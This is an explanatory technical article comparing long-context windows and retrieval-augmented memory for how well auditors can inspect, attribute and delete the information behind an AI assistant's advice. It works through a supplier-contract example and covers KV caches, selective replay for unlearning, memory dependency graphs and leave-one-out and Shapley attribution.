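# Long Context Windows and External Retrieval Memory Compared on Oversight and Auditability

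## The two designs and three tests of oversight

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Much of what it can state comes from training, which sets the billions of numbers inside the model, called weights. Training stops at some date and seldom covers a company's contracts or a patient's records, so someone who wants answers about such material has to supply it as text. The text a model can read at once when it produces an output is its context window, which is limited in size.

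Developers have two main ways of working within that limit. A long-context design puts all the relevant material in the context window. A retrieval design keeps the material in an external store, searches it for each question, and loads only the few retrieved passages into the window. The retrieval design is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a name from Lewis, Perez and colleagues' *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Long-context designs became practical later, as windows grew. *Beyond RAG*, an article by Pair, a Singapore government team that builds AI tools for officials, describes a jump from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in one year. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a window of one million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

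Most comparisons of the two designs concern accuracy and price. *LaRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of accuracy, tested eleven models on 2,326 cases and found neither design best overall. Oversight instead concerns whether people, or the monitoring programs they run, can see what shaped a decision, trace it to particular inputs, and correct the information the system uses.

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an AI assistant whether to renew a contract with a supplier. The company has 200 documents on the supplier: contracts, delivery records, inspection reports and letters. The assistant advises against renewal. One document is an outdated credit report that lists a large debt as unpaid, though the supplier paid it a year ago. The company later brings in an auditor, who wants to know whether this report led to the advice and to keep it from distorting future advice. If each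 document is 4,000 tokens long, the full set is 800,000 tokens.

### From documents to an answer with long context

With a long-context design, the assistant receives one very long prompt containing its instructions, the 200 documents and the manager's question. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of how language models run in practice, divides what happens next into two phases, prefill and decode.

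In prefill the model processes the prompt. It consists of a stack of layers, and at every layer it computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The system saves these in the KV cache so that the model need not read the text again for every new word. In decode the model writes the answer. For each new token it computes a third list, a query *q*, compares it with the key *k* of every earlier token, and mixes the values of those tokens in proportion to how well their keys match. In the standard form,

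weight of token *j* ∝ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*D*),

where *D* is the length of the lists. This is the step known as attention. At no point does the model put aside 195 documents and keep five. Every token gets some weight, often one very close to zero, and it gets a different weight at each layer and in each of several parallel units within a layer. The example model in the survey has 80 layers with eight sets of keys and values in each, so the supplier file would give rise to at least 512 million weights for every single token of the advice.

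The cache is correspondingly large. Its size in bytes is 2 × *L* × *H* × *D* × *S* × *b*, for *L* layers, *H* sets of keys and values per layer, *D* numbers in each key or value, *S* tokens of text and *b* bytes per number. The 2 accounts for storing keys and values separately. For a model with 70 billion weights, Li and colleagues put the cache at about 320 KiB per token and 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens. The supplier file would need about 244 GiB, all of it numbers that no auditor can read as text.

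The order of the documents also determines which cache entries depend on a given document. *Building py-kvcache* (2026) explains that the model forms each vector in the cache by attending only to earlier tokens. If the old credit report is sixtieth in the prompt, the entries for the 140 documents after it depend on it, while the entries for the 59 before it do not. Deleting only the report's own entries would not remove its influence on the entries for the later documents.

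Providers often keep a cache between requests because reusing it is much cheaper than processing the same documents again. OpenAI says in its guide to this practice that reuse requires the whole opening stretch of the prompt to match. So if the company removes the credit report and asks again, the system can reuse its work on at most the first 59 documents and must recompute everything after them. This helps with correction, because the new answer cannot draw on entries computed with the old report in the prompt. However, the old cache may remain on the provider's machines for a while. Developers using OpenAI's recent models can choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours, and OpenAI warns that the longer setting "does not set a deletion deadline".

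### From documents to an answer with retrieval

Before a retrieval system can answer questions, a program splits the documents into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts of similar meaning lie close together, and the passages and vectors go into the store. Lewis and colleagues built their store from the December 2018 version of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. OpenAI's file search tool defaults to passages of 800 tokens, each repeating the last 400 tokens of the one before. At those settings, the supplier file yields nine passages per document and 1,800 altogether. Most sentences then appear in two passages, so anyone who later wants to delete a sentence has to delete it from both.

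When the manager's question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector as well, and the retriever scores the stored passages against it. In the system of Lewis and colleagues, the probability of passage *z* for a query *x* was

*p*(*z* | *x*) ∝ exp(**d**(*z*) · **q**(*x*)),

where **d**(*z*) is the vector of the passage and **q**(*x*) that of the query. This is nearly the same formula as the one for attention. What differs is the use the system makes of it. The retriever scores whole passages, it does so before the model writes anything, and it drops all but the top few. A short log can hold the result.

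Commercial tools add steps between the user's question and the passages the model receives. OpenAI's tool rewrites the question, splits a complicated one into several searches, searches by both keyword and meaning, reranks the results, and by default passes on at most 20 passages. Developers can also set a minimum score and adjust the balance between keyword and meaning, as OpenAI's *Retrieval* describes. We assume the supplier assistant passes on five passages.

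In the last step, the system adds the five passages to the question, and the model reads the combined prompt. This prompt contains about 4,000 tokens of source text, compared with 800,000 in the other design. Prefill and decode then run as before.

### Inspection, attribution, and editing or deletion

An auditor can put either design to three tests. A system can pass one of them and fail the others.

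The inspection test is whether the auditor can recover the text the model was given when it produced the advice. With the long-context design, the auditor would have the full prompt, with all 200 documents in order. That record is nearly complete, although providers may add text, as OpenAI does when it puts a hidden system message before the developer's input. The record's length is a problem, because it runs to about 600,000 English words and would take about 40 hours to read at an ordinary pace.

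With the retrieval design, the auditor would have the query, the scores, the version of the store that the retriever searched, and the five passages that the model read. Reading the passages takes about a quarter of an hour. But the auditor has this record only if the system's developers decided to keep it. In OpenAI's *File search*, the tool returns the search results only if the developer asks for them. The version of the store is just as easy to lose, and without it the auditor cannot see what the retriever passed over. Suppose the file also contains a bank's letter confirming that the supplier paid, and the retriever ranked that letter sixth, so the model did not read it. The five passages would look in order, and the auditor could find the omission only by checking the other 1,795.

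That kind of miss is a known weakness. In October 2025 the DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, published guidance on retrieval systems titled *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode*. The guidance points out that passages can belong together logically without being close in meaning, so the search may fetch only some of them. It adds that nobody can reconstruct why the embedding model gave a passage the vector it did. The auditor can thus see that the bank's letter scored lower than the credit report, and by how much, but not why.

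Attribution, the harder test, is whether the auditor can tell which input affected the answer. In the supplier example, the auditor needs to know whether the advice would have been different without the old credit report. The full prompt shows only that the report was there, along with 199 other documents. If none of the five retrieved passages came from the report, the retrieval record shows that the model did not read it for this answer, so the auditor can rule it out. If one of them did, the auditor has five passages to consider instead of 200 documents, but still does not know whether the one from the report changed the advice. A citation in the answer does not settle this either, because the model might have made the same statement without the cited passage.

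The third test, editing or deletion, is whether someone can change what the system will use next time. Both designs appear to pass. With a long context window, the company can remove the credit report from the folder it uses to assemble the prompt. With retrieval, it can delete the report's nine passages from the store, though deleting only the passage that the retriever fetched would probably leave the same sentence in a neighboring one. The German authorities count this in favor of retrieval because entries in the store have addresses, so an operator can find and erase particular ones and apply ordinary retention periods to them.

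Deletion can conflict with inspection, though. An auditor who wants to reconstruct last spring's advice needs the store as it was then, including the old credit report. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system called Kumiho that keeps every past version of an entry, marks which one is current, and leaves outdated entries out of normal searches. This serves the auditor well but is less useful to a person who has a right to have the information erased.

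### What the two designs have in common

The two designs differ less in practice than the contrast so far suggests. The passages that a retriever fetches also enter a context window, and from then on the model processes them as a long-context system would, only with less text. It builds a KV cache over the five passages, tokens in later passages attend to tokens in earlier ones, and attention weight is spread across all five.

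The original RAG systems partly escaped this, because they read the passages separately. In one of the two versions that Lewis and colleagues built, the model computed the probability of an answer *y* once for each passage, and the system added up the results:

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over the top passages *z*.

Each term in the sum belongs to one passage, so its share of the total can measure that passage's part in the answer. The researchers tracked these shares in their other version, which can draw on a different passage for each token, as it wrote a quiz question about Hemingway. One passage dominated when the model began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and another when it began *A Farewell to Arms*. A system that places all its passages in one prompt has no such sum, so attributing its answer among five passages is the same problem as attributing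 it among 200 documents, on a smaller scale.

In both designs, the model can also draw on knowledge stored in its weights. In the Hemingway example, the shares evened out after the first word of each title, and the researchers suspected that the model was finishing the titles from memory. To test this, they gave the beginning of the question to the same model without retrieval, and it completed the title. On one set of questions, their system was right 11.8% of the time even when none of the passages it had fetched contained the answer.

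*Cited but Unused* (2026), a newer experiment, measures how common this is when a source is present. It separates parametric claims, which the model already had in its weights, from contextual claims, which depend on the supplied text. With no context, the six models still produced the same value for between 33% and 84% of the parametric claims and between 10% and 60% of the contextual claims. If newspapers reported the supplier's debt before training ended, the assistant might advise against renewal even after the credit report was removed from the prompt or the store. The DSK makes a related point about personal data, noting that a model can combine what it reads with what it learned in training and that the output may give no sign of this.

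The AI agents of 2026, which work through long tasks with tools, also complicate the comparison because they usually mix the two designs. A task that runs for days produces more text than any window can hold, so the developer has to shorten it. One method is compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary written by the model. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can request the summary or have the system make one when the text reaches a set length, and they can keep the most recent exchanges word for word. Developers can also run their own summarizer, which gives them the summary as ordinary text. OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted item that OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The developer can store this item and send it back but cannot read it, and so cannot inspect the earlier context the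 model is using.

Written notes are the other common method. Anthropic publishes a worked example of a research agent that reads a collection of documents over several sessions. The agent clears out bulky tool results that it can fetch again, compacts long conversations, and keeps notes in files for later sessions. The two methods can be used together. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, has a setting that warns the model to save material to its notes before compaction. UK AISI turns this setting on by default when compaction uses a model-written summary, and off when it uses the provider's own service. Suppose the supplier review took two weeks and the assistant noted early on that the supplier had unresolved debts. By the time the assistant gives its advice, the note is in both the window and the search results, but the credit report may be in neither.

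*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works and found that research on such agents has so far put more effort into accumulating and retrieving stored information than into governing it, recovering from errors in it or discarding it. The paper describes a failure that would fit the supplier case exactly, in which a summary from months ago overrides fresh evidence because it scores higher in the search. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another survey, likewise reports that memory systems commonly support writing and retrieving, while methods for detecting stale entries are much less developed.

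### The common claim

Engineers often simplify this to the rule of thumb that retrieval is auditable and long context is not. *Long-Context vs RAG in 2026* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, makes nearly the same claim, that retrieval returns passages a developer can show, link and audit, while long context ordinarily returns a synthesis with no provenance trail. Pair chose long context for its own chat assistant but still lists citations among the strengths of retrieval.

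The idea goes back to the first RAG paper, where Lewis and colleagues argued that people can directly revise the knowledge in an external store, and can inspect and interpret what the model draws from it. But they were writing in 2020, before today's long-context systems existed, and were comparing retrieval with models that had only their weights. The German authorities make the same comparison in their guidance when they write that stored information is easy to update, delete and disclose. But they add that a record of the sources makes only the model's input transparent, and that how the model turns that input into an answer remains as obscure as before.

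The claim that retrieval is easier to oversee needs different support when the alternative is a long-context design, because the 200 documents in the prompt are also ordinary files outside the weights, which anyone with access can read, correct or remove. Any advantage would have to come from something the search step adds, such as the shorter record or the log of what the retriever picked, and those would have to be more useful to an auditor than the passages the retriever left out.

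## Formal results on undoing a document's influence

Both designs seemed to pass the deletion test when the only concern was what the system would read next time. Deletion is harder once the assistant has read the old credit report and kept working. By then it may have written a note about the debt and drafted a plan that allows for it, and its KV cache holds values computed with the report in context. Removing the report from a folder or a store leaves these derived artifacts unchanged.

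In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) work out what it takes to undo the influence of a document an agent has read. This is a form of unlearning, which means making a system behave as if it had never received certain information. Most research on unlearning concerns a model's weights, where the exact method is to retrain without the data, and methods that need less computation are hard to verify. Information an agent picked up during a session is easier to remove, because the software can in principle run the session again without it.

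### The agent and its twin

The paper treats a session as a series of *T* steps. At step *t* the agent takes in an observation *o*ₜ, which can be a message from the user, an item from its memory or the output of a tool, and its state changes from *R*ₜ₋₁ to

*R*ₜ = *F*(*R*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ).

The function *F* is the model, with its weights fixed, and the software around it. The state *R* includes everything the software could rebuild, such as the KV cache, notes and summaries, and tool calls the agent has planned but not yet made. The information to forget, which the paper calls the target, first arrives at step τ.

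Suppose a twin of the agent goes through the same session, except that its observation at step τ lacks the target. Forgetting is exact if it turns the agent's final state into the twin's final state. An assistant that never mentions the debt again but still advises against the supplier because of it has not forgotten the credit report. An assistant that loses its notes on the delivery records along with the credit report also fails this standard, because the twin would still have those notes.

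The definition is the same whoever asks for the deletion, whether a user who withdraws consent or a program that flags a false or malicious document some time after the agent has read it. The researchers consider the second case more common, and in that case the user may never have seen the document.

### Two lemmas and a lower bound

The first lemma is that the agent and its twin share every state before step τ. They start in the same state and receive the same observations until step τ, and *F* always produces the same next state from the same state and observation. The real session has therefore already computed the first part of the twin's session, and the software can recover it by truncating the KV cache after step τ − 1.

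Under the second lemma, an auditor cannot certify anything the agent made from step τ onward as clean without token-level attribution, a measurement of how much each piece of text influenced the output. Each step reads the whole previous state, so every step after the target may have drawn on it. Some later work could still be free of its influence. If the assistant looked up a delivery address at step 150, the credit report probably made no difference, but certifying this would require attribution to show that the model did not use the affected part of its state. The lemma does not establish how much the target actually changed.

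Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, tested how changing one field in a prompt affects a model's cache and its decision. The prompt contained a rule, such as canceling an order only if it is pending, and a field with the order's status. Changing the status left the cache entries before the field unchanged. When Li replaced only the field's own entries and kept the rest of the old cache, the models mostly still decided by the old status, because they had worked out the conclusion while reading and stored it on later tokens such as punctuation and line breaks. Recomputing all the cache entries after the field as well fixed the decision. However, when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning before deciding, it read the field again, and replacing the field's entries was enough.

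The two lemmas lead to a lower bound on the cost of exact forgetting. Suppose an operator can read anything stored during the real session and can run *F*, but can do nothing else. In the worst case the twin's states all differ from the real ones from step τ onward, so the last useful state in storage is the one from step τ − 1. Each run of *F* moves the twin forward by one step. Getting from there to the end takes

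*T* − (τ − 1) = *T* − τ + 1 runs.

No exact method can do better under these rules. A simple method called selective replay does equally well. It restores the state from just before the target, leaves the target out and reruns the rest of the session.

In a session of 200 steps, forgetting a target that arrived at step 20 takes 181 steps, and forgetting one that arrived at step 190 takes 11. A full restart always takes 200. If we count each of the supplier documents as one step, forgetting the credit report in sixtieth place takes 141. The number of steps depends on how much came after the document, not on its length or importance, so a developer who expects to withdraw certain documents should put them last. Li notes that engineers already move changeable text to the end of a prompt, though to save computation.

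The bound counts steps, but some steps take much longer than others. Rereading recorded text is much faster than generating new text, so replaying 181 steps may take far less time than the original run. The bound also depends on which operations are permitted. For example, a company that had run a second assistant without the credit report from the start would already have the clean state, but it would have had to run everything twice.

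Editing the cache directly also falls outside the rules. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small add-on that replaces the cache entries of an unwanted passage with new ones meant to cancel its effect on later text. In a controlled test with prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, this worked nearly as well as recomputing everything after the passage. On questions about long documents, recomputing gave more correct answers but took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long. The edit is meant to produce the right behavior but leaves the later entries unchanged, so it doesn't give an auditor the kind of guarantee that replay does.

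### Where real agents break the assumptions

The proof that replay reaches the twin's state needs three assumptions.

The first is deterministic decoding, meaning that the same state and observation always produce the same output. The output of deployed models is usually partly random, so two runs of one session differ even when nobody has removed anything. In that case, the paper uses a weaker standard, which requires the agent's range of possible next actions to be close to the twin's. An auditor can check this only by comparing many runs.

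The second assumption is that the later observations are the ones the twin would have received. This fails as soon as someone reacts to the agent. If the manager responded to the assistant's remark about the unpaid debt by saying that the supplier should provide a bank guarantee, a replay would feed that response to an assistant that had never mentioned the debt. The researchers acknowledge that their formal guarantee does not cover human messages that would have been different.

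The third is that the agent has done nothing irreversible in the outside world since reading the target. Once the assistant has emailed the supplier a notice of non-renewal, replay cannot recall the email. Replay can even make things worse, because an agent may phrase a request slightly differently the second time, and Ding and colleagues warn that an outside service may treat it as a new request. Yao and colleagues guard against this by simulating such actions during replay. Agent frameworks let operators rewind an agent, but as *ACRFence* (2026) points out, restoring a saved state cannot undo what has happened on external services. Research on the problem is thin, and only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified offer any kind of rollback.

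Replay also requires the operator to have kept the observations, a saved state from before the target, and a provenance record, which is a log of which inputs led to which outputs and derived artifacts. Replay works even if nobody can read the artifacts. For example, a developer cannot edit the debt out of an encrypted summary like those OpenAI's compaction service returns, but can discard the summary and have the service make a new one from the cleaned history.

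### Tests of deletion, instructions, redaction and replay

Yao and colleagues tested selective replay on three sets of agent tasks. The target was a personal fact from memory in the 100 episodes from LongMemEval, and an identifier returned by a tool in the 100 from ToolSandbox. Another 80 episodes came from AgentDojo, which covers office, banking and travel tasks. In each episode, the agent read the target and then used it in an answer and, depending on the task, a summary or a plan. They compared replay with nine alternatives, all starting from the same state. They used Llama-3.1-8B as the main model and repeated the core comparison on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

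The table gives the main results for Llama. The first column of figures is the share of episodes in which the target appeared in an answer, a tool call or a new memory entry. For the next column, the researchers asked the agent six different questions on 30 episodes per task set and counted an episode if any of them elicited the target. The preference column comes from a separate test described below.

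| What the operator did | Leaks on LongMemEval / ToolSandbox / AgentDojo | Leaks under six questions | Acted as the revoked preference required | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86 / 100 / 97% | 100% | 100% | 36 |
| Deleted the memory record | 86 / 100 / 97% | – | 100% | 36 |
| Told the agent to forget | 38 / 72 / 0% | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| Redacted the source, kept derived artifacts | 84 / 94 / 39% | 73–97% | 80% | 200 |
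| Removed the source and derived artifacts, no replay | 0 / 0 / 0% | – | – | 36 |
| Selective replay | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0% | 32% | 133 |
| Full restart with a reusable cache | 0 / 0 / 0% | – | 32% | 202 |
| Full restart | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0% | 32% | 1,235 |

Deleting the memory record, which is what a "forget" button typically does, had no effect on the running session. Telling the agent to forget appeared to work better, but it appeared perfect on AgentDojo only because the tasks there never asked for the target. When asked what it had been told to forget, the agent often revealed it. Redaction failed because the agent's own summary and plan still contained the information. Removing the summary and plan as well stopped the leaks, but it also removed things the twin would have had, so the agent's tool calls still differed from the twin's.

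In the preference test, a user had ruled out one of two similar providers and later withdrawn the objection. The agent then had to choose between them. None of the agents mentioned the old objection, so a text search for it would have passed every method. After redaction, the agent still avoided the provider in 80% of cases, while the clean twin avoided it in 32% for other reasons. Replay removed the entire 48-percentage-point excess. This result matters most for the supplier case, where the auditor wants to know whether the credit report still affects the advice, even if the assistant never mentions it.

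Replay recomputed 9.3 times fewer tokens than a full restart, but only 1.5 times fewer than a restart that reuses the cache for the part before the target, as many systems already do. Even this smaller reduction depended on the test software knowing which later turns had nothing to do with the target. Half of the later turns in these sessions were unrelated, and the software could read them again instead of regenerating them. The second lemma assumes that nobody has this kind of attribution. When every later turn depended on the target, replay and the cached restart took the same amount of computation.

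As the theory predicts, replay on LongMemEval fell linearly as the target moved from the first turn to the last, from 1,218 tokens to 162, while a full restart stayed at 1,330. These sessions are tiny compared with the 800,000-token supplier file, and the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The lemmas hold for a model of any size, but the leak rates may not carry over. However, a newer benchmark, *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), reports that a request to forget changes nothing for most memory systems.

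Ramesh (2026), in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, applied the same standard to a very different model. Kimi Linear, with 48 billion weights, folds most of what it reads into a running state of fixed size, so a statement has no separate entries there to delete. When told to forget a code from an invented office record, the model still gave it in 33 of 40 cases. Blocking attention to the statement reduced this to zero, but someone who already suspected a particular code and could see the model's probabilities could still tell better than chance whether the model had read it. In all 80 contexts Ramesh checked, replay, which reprocesses what followed the statement, matched the state of a model that had never read it. Replay took 6.70 seconds for the oldest of 128 records, nearly as long as starting over, and no time for the newest, which had nothing after it.

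Ramesh's replay keeps later messages unchanged, so if one of them quotes the deleted statement, the model still reads it. Yao and colleagues have the agent regenerate its summaries and plans, which deals with copies the agent made but not copies people made.

### Why reading matters more than storing

These results apply to the two designs in different ways, depending on whether the model has read the document.

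If the retriever has never fetched a stored passage, that passage never entered an observation, so the agent is already in the same state as its twin and forgetting the passage takes no recomputation. Deleting it also leaves the results of earlier searches unchanged. If a search returns the top five passages, removing a lower-ranked one leaves the same five. (Keyword search is a small exception, since its scores often depend on how rare a word is across the whole store.) The retrieval log can serve as proof that no further work is needed. A long-context design never gets this benefit, because the model reads every document each time, even irrelevant ones.

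Once the model has read the passage, retrieval's only remaining advantage is that there is much less text to reprocess. For a single question with no memory carried over, the company would have to rerun the question on about 4,000 tokens of source text with retrieval, while with long context it would have to reprocess the 140 documents after the credit report, or 560,000 tokens. Both designs need the same kind of repair, and in both the earlier advice stands until someone asks again.

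For an agent that works for days, the number of steps to rerun is also the same with retrieval as with a long context. If the supplier review takes 200 steps and the retriever fetches the credit report at step 20, exact forgetting means rerunning 181 steps, as it would if someone had pasted the report into the prompt at that point. Deleting the report's nine passages from the store changes none of those steps. The report may also have affected later searches, because the assistant may have chosen its search terms after reading about the debt. The twin might have searched for something else and read other passages. To replay the session faithfully, the company needs the store as it stood at the time, minus the credit report, which is another reason to keep old versions of the store.

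Deletion is hard, then, because the model builds on a document after reading it. Retrieval helps to the extent that it keeps documents unread or starts each question with an empty context window. An agent that fetches passages within one long session loses much of that benefit.

Deleting text from a session does not always remove its influence. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, studied applications that drop a rejected line of work from the transcript but keep using the old KV cache. Across seven open-weight models, the leftover cache alone changed 25 of 63 decisions, although the text sent to the model no longer contained the rejected material. Rebuilding the cache corrected all 25. Caches that the system looks up by matching the text avoid this problem, and the researchers did not examine commercial providers' hidden caches. An auditor reading the transcript of an affected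 session would find no trace of the material that changed the decision, whether the system used a long context window or external retrieval memory.

Even in the easy case, deleting a document may not remove a fact from the store, because the store may also hold that fact elsewhere, such as in a letter that repeats the credit report's figures. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) examined models trained to look facts up in an external store instead of learning them. With the store switched off, the models almost never gave a deleted answer. But in a variant where similar entries stayed in the store after the deletion, they still gave the deleted answer 13.6% of the time.

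### Deleting derived artifacts from a store

Derived artifacts also accumulate in the store, where an agent saves its summaries and notes for later. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes summaries, cached outputs and saved procedures that stay visible after their source is gone. Replaying the whole session would fix them, but a store that records which entries came from which can fix them with less work.

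Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, set out such a rule for medical assistants with long-term memory. They treat the store as a graph, with an arrow from each memory to every summary, reflection or fact the agent derived from it. For a set *D* of memories to delete, the dependency closure is everything derived that someone can reach by following the arrows:

Dep(*D*) = {*v* : there is a path from some *m* in *D* to *v*}.

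The rule removes both *D* and Dep(*D*). It is the store's version of the second lemma, except that an entry, whatever its date, counts as affected only if a recorded path leads to it.

In practice the system deletes less than the formula would. It first puts the deleted memories on a blocklist so that searches skip them. It then follows the arrows, marks reflections as outdated and lowers a count of the links supporting each shared entry, deleting only entries whose count reaches zero. Suppose a supplier summary draws on the credit report and on 30 delivery records. The formula would delete the summary, but the working system keeps it, including any mention of the unpaid debt, because the delivery records still support it.

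The formal guarantee is that searches that consult the blocklist never return a blocked memory, and that anything derived from a deleted memory is either marked as outdated or has its count lowered. Both conditions can hold while the shared summary still mentions the debt. The guarantee also doesn't cover a program that reads the database without consulting the blocklist, or an assistant that still has the deleted memory in its context window. In the last case, the company would still need replay.

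Even after replay, a model that knows the deleted fact from training can state it in a later conversation and save it to the store again. To address this, Wang and colleagues' system also retrains the model to be uncertain about the deleted material, which requires access to the weights. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that forgetting in the store and forgetting in the model are separate guarantees, and success at one is not evidence of success at the other. In tests on three sets of medical questions, deletion from the store cut accuracy on the forgotten items from 68–84% to 14–30%, while accuracy on the rest barely changed.

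*Stashbird* (2026) keeps entries that still have support and removes the others, much as Wang and colleagues do, but it handles shared summaries more strictly. It withdraws every affected summary from search until the system has written a new one, which amounts to a replay limited to the summary. The benchmark *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests deletion against a similar standard, comparing a system that saw and deleted a record with one that never saw it.

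All these rules depend on the arrows being right. Ding and colleagues point out that a system which condenses its memories into loose summaries may already have destroyed the links that a deletion would need to follow. A system could instead record everything the agent read at each step, but according to *MemShift* (2026) such a list only approximates what the result depended on. A summary the assistant wrote with the credit report in view would count as dependent on the report even if the model used nothing from it, and the company would discard good work. To avoid that, someone has to find out which of the passages the model read affected what it wrote.

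## Removal experiments that find which passages changed an answer

The most direct way to learn whether a passage affected an answer is to remove it and see what changes. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use the term context attribution for scoring each part of the context by how much it contributed to a response.

A passage can contribute to a statement without supporting it. If the assistant misreads a delivery record and writes that the supplier was late, the record contributed to that statement but does not support it. The model might leave the record out of its citations, because citations are meant to point to support, but a removal experiment could still find it.

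### Scoring one passage at a time

To test whether a passage such as the credit report changed an answer, researchers keep the original answer and calculate how likely the model was to write it, first with the passage and then without. An auditor could instead rerun the assistant without the passage and compare the two answers, but the wording can vary between runs even when the context stays the same. The probability of an answer *R* to a question *Q*, given the context *C*, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Since the answer already exists, the model can process it together with the prompt in a single pass.

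The difference between the two results is the leave-one-out score. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write it for passage *s*ᵢ as

τᵢ = log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C*) − log *p*(*R* | *Q*, *C* without *s*ᵢ).

A score of 0.7 means that the answer was about twice as likely with the passage as without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this score as their threshold for counting a passage as relevant. A negative score means that the passage made the answer less likely. If the assistant took account of the bank's letter confirming the payment, the letter should have a negative score, because removing it would make advice against renewal more likely.

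The auditor can also score a single sentence of the answer, keeping the words before it fixed, but this can mislead. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that says a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34 years old. Removing the source for his birth year may have no effect on the second sentence, because the year still appears in the first. Likewise, if the assistant writes that the supplier has a large unpaid debt and then advises against renewal, a test of the advice alone could miss the credit report's influence. The auditor would also have to test the sentence about the debt and any reasoning the assistant wrote before the advice.

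Removing a passage can also change the meaning of those that remain. If one passage names a company and the next begins "It still owes the bank", removing the first may make "It" refer to whichever company the text named earlier.

These calculations need the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which many but not all commercial services provide. Without them, an auditor can compare the text of a new answer with the original, but this brings back some of the variation between runs.

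### Repeated facts and facts that work together

Leave-one-out understates the influence of two passages when they contain the same fact, such as the credit report and a letter that repeats its figures. If the auditor removes either one, the assistant can still read about the debt in the other. Both score close to zero, although together they may account for the whole decision.

Another method is to give the model each passage on its own and measure how likely the original answer becomes. This finds both copies of the debt, but it fails when the answer depends on combining passages. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads that Alice is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Charlie, and concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. Neither passage alone makes this answer likely. Similarly, a contract in the supplier file might forbid renewal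 with any company that owes more than €2 million, while the credit report lists a debt of €3 million.

The table works through both cases with invented numbers. The scores are in percentage points and compare probabilities directly, without logarithms.

| | Both passages state the debt | The advice needs both passages |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the advice with neither / one / both | 20 / 90 / 90% | 20 / 20 / 90% |
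| Leave-one-out score of each passage | 0 | 70 |
| Score of each passage tested alone | 70 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each passage | 35 | 35 |

The Shapley value in the last row comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Imagine adding the passages to an empty prompt one at a time. The Shapley value of a passage is the average change in probability when that passage arrives, taken over every possible order. When both passages state the debt, the first to arrive raises the probability by 70 points and the second by nothing, so each averages 35. When the advice needs both, the second to arrive brings the 70 points, and the average is again 35. For *n* passages the formula is

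φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *s*ᵢ) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other passages, |*S*| is the number of passages in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the probability of the original answer when the model reads only those passages.

Shapley values thus reveal the credit report's influence in both cases, but they do not show the company what to delete. To change the advice, the company has to remove both passages if each states the debt, but only one if the advice depends on combining them. The auditor can tell which case applies by removing the passages separately and then together.

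The number of sets is a more serious problem. Five passages can form 32 sets, while 200 can form about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Researchers therefore usually estimate the values from a few random orderings of the passages, each requiring about one run per passage.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. It stores each token of the context with a vector for the words that come before it. For a chosen token in the answer, it finds the stored tokens with the most similar preceding words and uses them to vote on what comes next. Exact Shapley values are practical to compute for such a vote, so the method can work on single names and numbers. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy 11–23% higher than earlier methods at this level of detail. An auditor could use it to look for the source of the €3 million figure. However, the scores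 explain the vote, and they explain the language model only to the extent that it behaves similarly.

### The cost of leave-one-out

Leave-one-out takes *n* + 1 runs for *n* passages, one with the full context and one for each removal. If each passage has *L* tokens, the first run covers *nL* tokens and each of the others covers (*n* − 1)*L*. Leaving aside the question and the answer, the total is

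*nL* + *n*(*n* − 1)*L* = *n*²*L*.

For a small version of the supplier file, with 200 passages of 100 tokens each, the long-context design needs 201 runs and 4,000,000 tokens. With five retrieved passages of the same length, the retrieval design needs six runs and 2,500 tokens. The retriever reduces the number of passages by a factor of 40, so it reduces the number of tokens needed for attribution by a factor of 40², or 1,600.

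The gap is wider for the full file, where scoring 200 documents of 4,000 tokens each takes 160 million tokens, compared with 20,000 for five retrieved passages of 800 tokens each. Computing exact Shapley values for five passages of 100 tokens each would take only 8,000 tokens, so an auditor can use this method on a retrieval system, although it is infeasible for the long prompt.

Liu and colleagues developed several ways to reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out. The first is to reuse the KV cache for the text before the removed passage. In theory, this saves about half the work on average across all the passages, which would reduce the processing for the small supplier file to about 2 million tokens. In practice, it made the calculation 1.6 times faster.

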